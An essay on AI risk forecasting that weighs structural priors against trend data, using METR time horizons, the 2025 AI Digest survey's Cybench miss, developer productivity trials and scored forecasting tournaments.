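# When structural priors should yield to direct data in AI risk forecasting

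## Structural priors and direct data

Forecasters of AI risk estimate the likelihood and timing of events such as AI systems taking over the research at an AI company, or a terrorist using a chatbot to build a weapon. Most of these events have no long history to count from, so forecasters rely on their understanding of how companies, governments and technologies work, and on measurements of what AI can do and how fast that is changing. The two often agree. Forecasting is harder when the measurements keep moving in a direction the forecaster wouldn't expect from that understanding.

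A *structural prior* is an expectation that a forecaster forms from their understanding of how a system works, before looking at data on the quantity being forecast. If the system is an organisation, such as a company or regulator, the expectation is an *institutional prior*. One example is the expectation that AI companies will keep quiet about results that make their models look dangerous. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, many people who forecast 2025 scores on the hacking benchmark Cybench relied on this prior and guessed too low.

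A *theoretical prior* concerns the technology or the economy itself. The 2026 post *METR Time Horizons* estimated AI progress at about tenfold a year on one measure and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) took up a sizable fraction of spending on computing power. That share cannot keep rising, so any speed-up that comes from raising it must end.

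*Direct data* are past measurements of the quantity in question, or of something close to it. The best-known series in AI forecasting is the *time horizon*, which comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. From the results METR fits a curve

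$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta\,\log_2 t$$

where $p(t)$ is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a human time $t$, $\alpha$ reflects how able the AI is, and $\beta$ how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the $t$ at which $p(t)$ equals one half, which happens when $\log_2 t = \alpha/\beta$. For GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, it is about four minutes. This is the length of the task for a human, and has nothing to do with how long the AI runs.

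Even "direct" data involve some modelling. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that the time horizon has grown exponentially.

*Trend extrapolation* assumes that the measured rate of change will continue. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon of 11 leading models had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Extending that trend to tasks of one working month (167 hours) gave an 80% confidence interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030. Using the faster pace of 2024–2025 gave a date as early as the start of 2027.

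A *proxy* is a quantity that forecasters measure in place of the one that matters. Whether a number is a proxy depends on the question. The time horizon is direct data for predicting METR's chart next year, but a proxy for predicting when AI will be able to run a research programme. METR's original tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check, unlike most jobs. In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that growth was still exponential for some capabilities, but that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

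### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a probability. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 75% is odds of 3, or "3 to 1". The rule is then a single multiplication:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

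Suppose a forecaster is 75% confident that growth in time horizons has slowed this year. New models come out, and their horizons fit the old trend. The forecaster estimates that such results had a 20% chance if growth had slowed (one strong release could hide a slowdown) and an 80% chance if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, so the odds fall from 3 to 0.75, a probability of about 43%. For someone who started at 95%, the odds would fall from 19 to 4.75, a probability of about 83%. These inputs are invented, but the example shows how two people can update correctly on the same data and still disagree.

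Most of the difficulty is in estimating the 20%, because the forecaster has to say what results to expect if the prior is right, and people often hold structural priors without having done so. If the results were equally probable whether or not the prior is right, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the forecast should not move, which is sometimes the correct outcome. METR declines to fit a logistic curve, the S-shape of growth that levels off, partly because the early stretch of such a curve looks like an exponential. A forecaster who expects a ceiling a decade away should therefore expect on-trend results now, and those results are barely evidence against that ceiling, though they do count against a ceiling expected this year.

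### What makes a forecast scoreable

To be scored, a forecast needs a question with a date and a clear test for the answer. It also needs a probability and a rule that turns the probability and the outcome into a score. Nobody can check the claim "AI risk will probably grow", because it has no date or clear test.

The test is hard to write. One question in the survey behind the Cybench forecasts, which the AI Digest ran for 2025 with 421 participants, was whether OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for AI persuasion from medium to high. OpenAI removed the category in April, so the question had no answer. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, that prediction platforms also have to narrow broad targets such as "artificial general intelligence" to something they can verify. The narrower target is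 easier to reach, which probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those of surveys with broader definitions.

For the scoring rule, most forecasters use some version of the one that the meteorologist Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed for weather forecasts. For $n$ occasions with several possible outcomes each,

$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j}(f_{ij}-E_{ij})^2$$

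where $f_{ij}$ is the forecast probability of outcome $j$ on occasion $i$, and $E_{ij}$ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. For yes-or-no questions forecasters now usually count only the "yes" side, which halves everything, so that the *Brier score* runs from 0 to 1 and a forecast of 50% always earns 0.25.

Brier wanted a rule that would give forecasters no reason to report probabilities they don't believe. If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely, stating 70% gives an expected score of $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$, where lower is better. Stating 100% gives 0.30, and no number has a better expected score than 70%.

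A score also needs a baseline for comparison. Brier's example was a set of ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19 on the original scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, so the real forecasts showed some skill. The AI Digest survey also asked whether OpenAI's risk ratings would rise for cybersecurity, for model autonomy, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The median forecasts were 60%, 65% and 30%, and all three ratings rose. Those medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to every question. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

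### Inside view and outside view

The contrast between structural priors and direct data is different from the older contrast between the "inside view" and the "outside view", though readers who know the forecasting literature may confuse the two.

The terms "inside view" and "outside view" come from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. *Beware the 'inside view'* describes how Kahneman assembled a team in the 1970s to write a textbook for a school curriculum on judgment and decision making. The members each wrote down how long a finished draft would take, and their estimates clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight more years. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the forecast based on similar teams a fluke, and says it shouldn't count as evidence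 for the method. The team's own estimate was an inside view, which *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes as anchoring predictions on plans and scenarios. The outside view starts from the statistics of similar cases.

Structural priors can be inside or outside views, because they can rest on either a causal story or a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases. "AI growth will level off because power for data centres will run short" is a causal story. "AI growth will level off because growth in earlier technologies did" appeals to a reference class, and is an outside view by any definition. Trends also count as outside views in current usage. A forecaster with a base rate and a forecaster with a trend line can therefore both say they are taking the outside view, so the label doesn't help to choose between their forecasts.

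Kahneman's own usage further blurs the distinction between the inside and outside views. The textbook team had extrapolated from the two chapters it had already written, which were easier than the later ones and written when the team was most enthusiastic. Kahneman counts this trend within a single project as part of the inside view, while a trend across many AI models usually counts as part of the outside view.

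In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo lists eight things that people call the outside view, among them reference classes, trend extrapolation, deference to experts and a feeling that a claim is too weird. Forecasting research gives some reason to trust reference classes, and Kokotajlo objects that people extend this trust to the other items because they share the label. He proposes dropping the label and saying whether a prior comes from a model, a reference class or intuition. That seems right, and it matters for the arithmetic above because a starting probability based on a reference class of forty cases should be firmer than one based on a hunch.

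### Where each can mislead

A forecaster with a strong structural prior can explain away almost any conflicting data, for example by saying that the benchmark is unrepresentative or that the latest jump was a one-off. Each excuse may be reasonable on its own, but after enough of them the forecaster is no longer letting evidence change the prior.

Some forecasters did revise their forecasts in response to new evidence. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, call the share of this speedup that METR attributed to AI "very unexpected". They had been forecasting the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best humans without AI. The most bullish of them had given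 even odds of this happening before 2029. After the estimate, all of them thought it likely to happen in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. The size of the revision is debatable, since METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. But the forecasters published their old forecast, the new evidence and their new forecast, so others can check the revision.

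Forecasts based on trends can also be wrong. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which proposes a competing hypothesis, notes that METR's straight-line fit to the logarithm of the horizon has an $R^2$ of 0.98, meaning that release date accounts for nearly all the variation. A close fit to existing data can't show that the conditions behind the trend will last. Measurements are also less reliable at the top of the range. In May 2026 METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on its task set, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

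How much such errors matter depends on whether they affect the trend's level or its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at one doubling every four months it shifts a forecast date by only roughly five months.

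The gap between proxy and target can be much bigger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons derived from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about real work inside the companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark figures are converted from a different index of AI ability, which may account for some of the gap. Taken at face value, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. Naam argues that the gap is widening. If so, horizons for real work are growing more slowly than benchmark-based ones, and forecasters can't correct for the gap by adding a fixed delay.

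So neither the prior nor the trend deserves to win by default. A forecaster who finds them in conflict can work through it in this order:

1. Write the prior out as separate claims, each with a date and an observation that would count against it. "Growth will slow" becomes "the 50% time horizon will take more than seven months to double during 2027".
2. Set a starting weight before looking at the new data, preferably from how similar expectations have done in scored forecasts. A weight chosen afterwards is too easy to bend towards the answer one wants.
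3. Calculate the update with a likelihood ratio.
4. Test the particular prior. For a theory that growth must stop, this means evidence on the mechanism, such as whether spending on reinforcement learning really has levelled off. For an expectation about a company or a regulator, it means looking at what the organisation did when restraint was costly.
5. Check for reasons to keep the prior anyway. The proxy may have come apart from its target, or the process behind the trend may have changed, so that past data no longer describe it.

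## Writing the prior as a chain of testable claims

An expectation such as "AI companies will keep quiet about dangerous results" summarizes an argument with several steps, any of which could be false while the others are true. Forecasters who haven't spelled out those steps can't say which evidence bears on the expectation, or which part to give up after a wrong forecast. They can fix this by writing out the steps and asking, for each one, what would be visible by some date if it were false and whether anyone has already looked.

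The AI Digest survey for 2025 is a good case to practise on because the forecasts, the outcomes and some of the forecasters' reasoning are public.

### The Cybench forecast

Cybench consists of 40 tasks from professional "capture the flag" contests, in which teams race to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The fastest human team needed 2 minutes for the easiest task and almost 25 hours for the hardest. According to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and the organisers told respondents that the best score so far was 35%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%. The actual score was 82%, which Anthropic published in its report on the model Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, writes that the model solved 32 of the 39 tasks Anthropic ran.

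The expectation that companies would keep quiet about high scores, which lowered some of the forecasts, rests on an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. AI models get better at hacking tasks during 2025.
2. Outsiders take a high score as a sign that the model could help with real cyberattacks.
3. The scrutiny that follows costs a company more than it gains by publishing.
4. Companies therefore don't publish high scores.

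The survey question also needs the easily overlooked claim that nobody else publishes a high score either. The rules, listed in Manifold's prediction market on the same question, *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, allowed any AI system up to ten attempts per task, as long as it cost no more than paying a human and had no unfair advantage. A single published score from a developer or outside tester was enough.

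Hacking ability did rise, and high scores did look dangerous, at least to Anthropic, which published them. Anthropic ran Cybench as part of its testing for catastrophic risks, and the same report describes a partly AI-automated espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a state. The claim that companies don't publish such scores visibly failed. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (October 2025) reported that the success rate of the company's models on Cybench, with ten attempts per task, had risen from 35.9% to 76.5% in about six months. The 82% came with Anthropic's next large model.

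The reason is probably that the claim about the downsides of a high score was also wrong. Anthropic addressed the October announcement to security teams and used the scores to argue that they should start working with AI. So a high score was partly an advertisement, a benefit that the forecasters' argument left out. The downsides may also have been smaller than the forecasters assumed, because Anthropic's safety policy set no threshold for hacking ability. A high score therefore didn't automatically commit the company to anything, although it said it was adding safeguards anyway. We know that Anthropic published the scores, but outsiders can't see how it weighed these things, so this explanation is an inference.

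### What forecasters could have checked beforehand

The easiest test was to check whether anyone was already publishing hacking scores. On 19 November 2024, eleven days before the survey opened, the US and British governments' AI safety institutes published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, which reported that the model scored 32.5% on 40 public hacking challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. A month later, with the survey still open, the institutes' *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reported a score of 45% for o1 on a similar set. Both companies had let the institutes test their models before or around release, knowing that they might publish the results.

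The low scores weaken this evidence. The institutes judged o1 largely on a par with earlier models, so OpenAI had little to hide. A forecaster who expects silence about *high* scores should not be very surprised to see low ones published. The likelihood ratio is below 1, but perhaps only slightly.

A better test would be a case in which a company had something alarming to report, and one came within months. By May 2025, as Binksmith and colleagues noted in their update, OpenAI had published a score of 70% for its Deep Research system on its own set of professional-level hacking tasks, compared with 23% for o1. It had also written that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. If a forecaster had written in January that no leading company would publish such an alarming result by June, they would have known they were wrong with more than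 half the year left.

The survey also contained a hint. Four of its questions were about the risk ratings OpenAI gave its own models, and they made sense only because OpenAI was already publishing those ratings.

### How probable the whole chain was

Writing out the links also makes it possible to put a number on the argument. The chance that every link holds is

$$P(L_1)\times P(L_2\mid L_1)\times\cdots\times P(L_n\mid L_1,\dots,L_{n-1})$$

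where $L_1$ to $L_n$ are the links and each factor is the probability of a link if the ones before it are true. Four links at 80% each give 41%. A fifth brings this down to 33%.

For Cybench, the hardest claim to support is that nobody will publish. Suppose a forecaster expects a best public score of 82% if anyone publishes and 45% if nobody does. Their median forecast should drop to 45% only if they think it more likely than not that nobody will publish. If three developers could publish and decided independently, each would need a 79% chance of staying silent for the chance of complete silence to reach 50%. Outside testers could also publish, which makes complete silence less likely. Real forecasts are more spread out than this, and companies watch one another, so a shared habit of secrecy could make complete silence more likely than it would be if they decided independently. Still, showing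 that companies have an incentive not to report falls far short of showing that none will.

The formula is easy to misuse in two ways. One is to forget that the conclusion can be true even if the chain breaks. For example, developers might not publish Cybench scores because they had stopped running Cybench. The full probability is therefore the chance that the chain holds, plus the chance that it breaks multiplied by the chance that the conclusion is true if the chain does break. The other is to split an argument into many links and give each one 80% out of habit, which makes almost any argument look improbable. Some links are close to certain once the earlier ones hold, and they should get 98%.

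### How much of the miss this explains

The evidence that fear of scrutiny lowered the forecasts is weak. Only a few dozen of the 345 people who answered the Cybench question gave written reasons, and they may have reasoned differently from the rest. Epoch AI based its explanation on those reasons and presents it as a guess.

Epoch AI also suspects that respondents failed to extrapolate. Some said the benchmark looked hard without explaining how they turned that into a number. Epoch AI may be right, but Cybench had only appeared in August 2024, so respondents had very little trend to extend.

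Another cause of the miss is the starting point. The organisers told respondents that the record was 35% because they did not know about o1's 45%. The median forecast was 62%, a gain of 27 points. The same gain from 45% would have given 72%, halving the gap to the outcome. Respondents might not have added the same gain to a higher base, and some answered before the o1 result came out. But the outdated record could account for as much of the miss as a wrong theory of companies.

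A good Cybench forecast also doesn't show that someone understood the companies better. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that worked on the survey, reports that three of the group's staff forecast Cybench particularly well compared with other respondents. They did worst on two other benchmarks, where they expected faster progress than occurred, so they may simply have expected fast progress in general.

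The prior still fails because its claim that companies wouldn't publish was false, however many people relied on it. It remains uncertain how many of the 20 points a forecaster would have gained by dropping that claim.

### The survey's other results

The remaining questions show that forecasters missed in both directions, and for different reasons.

| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
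|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (1 = a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55% (72% after OpenAI announced o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity risk rating rises to medium | Low | 60% | Yes |
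| OpenAI's model autonomy risk rating rises to medium | Low | 65% | Yes |
| OpenAI's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rating rises to high | Medium | 30% | Yes |
| OpenAI's persuasion risk rating rises to high | Medium | 40% | No answer (OpenAI dropped the category) |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

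SWE-Bench Verified is the only benchmark on which forecasters overshot. They argued that companies were optimising for it and that scores usually climb quickly in the middle of their range. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and finds the lower outcome slightly puzzling. The starting point may be part of the explanation, as on Cybench, where both the starting number and the forecast were too low. On SWE-Bench Verified, some respondents started too high, from the 72% that OpenAI reported for o3. Binksmith and colleagues did not count that score because it was the best of five attempts and the question allowed only one.

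On OSWorld, the cautious forecasters' theoretical prior was that the tasks needed visual skills that language models lacked. But an AI can do much of OSWorld by typing commands, without looking at the screen. Epoch AI says that few people probably knew this at the time, but anyone could have checked it by going through a sample of the tasks. Spending an hour on that would have been more useful than thinking about how well language models see.

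On the biological and chemical question, OpenAI's rating would rise to high if a model either enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat or gave meaningful help to anyone with basic training. Many respondents argued that a model would struggle to help create truly new threats, and on Epoch AI's account they were right. But they were wrong about help for novices, which was enough to raise the rating. Fear of scrutiny may also have contributed, though it should then have lowered the forecasts for all four ratings, and respondents put two of them above 50%. Resolving the question as "yes" also took some judgment. OpenAI rewrote its risk categories in April 2025, and in May the organisers expected to leave the question unresolved.

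The largest miss was on revenue, where only 58% of respondents' 80% confidence intervals contained the outcome, compared with 70% for Cybench. Many respondents extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, but they started from $4.7 billion, which relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Tripling the correct baseline would still have given too low a forecast, $19.2 billion, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Cotra made the same mistake with a forecast of about $17 billion, and also suspects the baseline. Extrapolating from direct data can therefore fail because the data is out of date or because growth speeds up.

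### Why the last link needs its own test

Even when the early links hold, the last one needs its own test. Medicine has a well-known example of how badly things can go when people take it for granted.

Doctors in the 1980s knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die if their hearts produced frequent extra beats. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats, so it seemed to follow that they would save lives. Doctors were already prescribing them when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they reduced deaths.

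Its design isolated the last link. The investigators first gave each patient a drug and checked whether the extra beats went away. Only patients who responded entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The earlier links therefore held for every patient in the comparison. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, reported that over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). The investigators had stopped this part of the trial early, in 1989.

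The drugs were meant to prevent deaths from disturbed heart rhythm, but 43 patients on the drugs died this way, compared with 16 on placebo. The drugs suppressed the harmless-looking beats and apparently provoked fatal rhythms in damaged hearts. The doctors' chain left out the possibility that the drugs could also cause the deaths they were meant to prevent.

The Cybench argument had the same gap. It linked publication to scrutiny and scrutiny to cost, but left out publication's effect on customers. When checking the last link in a chain, it helps to ask what other effects the cause has.

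### Putting the data through the same test

A benchmark score is a proxy, like the extra beats in CAST. A forecaster who drops a prior because benchmarks are rising, and concludes that AI will soon speed up AI research, also relies on a chain of claims. The model has to do as well on real work as on self-contained tasks. Its users have to save more time than they spend instructing it, waiting and checking, and that saved time has to lead to more finished work.

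The first of these claims still did not hold in late 2026, at least in one workplace. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index of benchmark results.

METR tried to measure how much time AI saves developers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 developers who had spent an average of five years on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When they could use AI, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's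 models of the time. Because the developers defined the tasks in advance, producing longer code or splitting the work into more pieces wouldn't inflate the measured benefit, which was a weakness of earlier field studies.

The measure was

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI forbidden}} - 1$$

so a negative number means that AI saves time. Before starting, the developers expected −24%. Economists expected −39% and machine learning experts −38%. The result was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. Afterwards the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

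Forecasters should not generalise the slowdown, because the developers knew their code extremely well and worked on mature projects with strict quality standards. Becker and colleagues warn that many of the causes they identified are specific to that setting. The gap between belief and measurement matters more for forecasting, because so much evidence about AI's usefulness comes from asking users. The developers thought tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI, but the measured figure was 1.19, so they were off by a factor of about 1.5. When Anthropic surveyed 18 of its technical staff about Claude Opus 4.5, mostly heavy users of its coding tool, the median estimate was that the model doubled their productivity. If that estimate was too high by the same factor, the real gain would be about a third. Nobody knows whether the factor applies to other people and newer tools, but a forecaster should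 not treat a self-reported doubling as a measurement.

Some forecasters did adjust. The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* before the trial came out, and later acknowledged that its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025 had been too high. It now thinks AI reached roughly that level of usefulness in late 2025.

METR's second attempt shows how a good test can stop working. From August 2025 it ran a similar experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated the effect at −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both estimates point to a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR calls the data unreliable because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks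 they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. The missing tasks are the ones where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimate, but it can't determine how much larger from this experiment.

METR has since tried other ways around the problem. In early 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers and asked how much more *value* they produced with AI, rather than how much faster they worked (METR, 2026). The two can differ when, for example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart that would have taken days by hand. The speed-up is enormous, but the researcher would not otherwise have bothered to make the chart. Asking about value is better, but the answers are still self-reports.

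METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is good evidence that newer models help more on this sort of task. But because every participant could use AI, the pilot does not measure the speed-up over working without AI, which is the number that most forecasts of AI research need.

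Even a real saving for one worker may not benefit the organisation. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses 300 million work events from 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but software output rose by less. For AI agents, the cause was code review, in which a colleague checks a change before it enters the product. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. A forecaster could have written that link down in advance as "reviewers will keep up" and tested it against firms' own records.

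METR's study of Anthropic skips these intermediate links and looks at whether a company that uses AI heavily is improving its models faster. It estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so readers can't check it. METR also measured the pace of progress largely on tasks with clear answers. The study is therefore fairly direct evidence that AI is speeding up progress on benchmarks, but a forecaster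 who cares about messier research still has to test the link from benchmarks to real work.

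## Setting a starting weight from scored forecasts

After splitting a structural prior into claims, a forecaster needs a starting probability for each one. The best guide is how accurate similar expectations have been. The record of scored AI forecasts is short, and much of it comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022.

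### The 2022 tournament

The 169 participants were superforecasters (people with a top record in earlier forecasting tournaments) and experts in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They had incentives to forecast accurately and to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on those 38 questions.

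AI progress surprised both groups. The table gives the average probability that each assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
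| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these are probabilities that progress would be at least as fast as it was, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Both are far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

For setting a weight, how people did against two mechanical rules matters more. The rules were a no-change forecast, which assumes that the latest value will persist, and trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters beat neither rule over the 38 questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change forecast, but it did not clearly beat trend extrapolation.

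The participants weren't bad forecasters. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would be about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. The institute's explanation is that the questions suited simple rules. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and others were about slow-moving quantities whose trends continued. A forecaster could score well on the unlikely events by always answering "no", without understanding the subject.

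That explanation limits what we can learn about AI from the result. A no-change forecast would have failed badly on the four AI outcomes, because the scores rose so much. The comparison also pools all the questions, so it doesn't show how well extrapolation did on AI alone. It does show that thoughtful people, even superforecasters, have no record of improving on the trend when they depart from it.

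The AI forecasts may have been so low partly because forecasters expected spending on training to grow slowly. The post *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* converts the tournament's forecasts into inputs for Epoch AI's model of AI progress. The superforecasters' answers implied that spending would grow by 6% to 11% a year and the experts' answers implied 6% to 20%, while Epoch AI's own range was 34% to 91%. Both groups of forecasters seem to have held a theoretical prior that spending couldn't keep rising quickly, and to have applied it almost at once.

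On climate technology, the participants made the opposite mistake and overestimated progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. For machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

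So forecasters are not always too cautious about technology. They expected carbon capture to take off and AI progress to slow, when neither change had started. I would guess that both errors came from an assumption about how technologies develop, although the institute does not say so.

### Forecasts made since 2024

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the general public. Because LEAP returns to the same people, it can show whether individuals change their minds, which ordinary surveys can't. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for artificial general intelligence in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061, in a paper published in 2018, to 2047 in a 2023 survey. They leave open whether the researchers were learning from events or following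 an old habit of placing the milestone 15 to 25 years away.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with his own and other people's forecasts. Todd writes about AI and is a member of the LEAP panel. The table combines some of his comparisons with LEAP's results.

| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome so far |
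|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd, from August 2025 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), 2026 | Median LEAP expert, late 2025 | 14% | 33% shortly after the survey closed |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Median LEAP expert, April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90bn | $100bn by July 2026 |
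| AI solves an unsolved mathematics problem of Millennium Prize type | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | Median of about 2054 | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |

The most striking result is in the last row, on the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, 21 months after the survey and about 28 years before the median date. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had expected more progress than most people, but had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. His structural reason was that there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers, as on FrontierMath, and having new ideas. The AI critic Gary Marcus had called such progress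 "pure fantasy" when Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted it in July 2025.

The programming result is weaker evidence than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* takes it as a sign that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, but a reader's comment under that post points out that the set had only 15 problems. The forecast of 14% therefore meant about two problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five. Before GPT-5.2, the top four models had each solved only one problem but had solved three different ones between them, so the models' combined ability rose less than the best single score did. However, Todd puts the best score by the end of 2025 at 53%, or eight problems, with a full year still to go.

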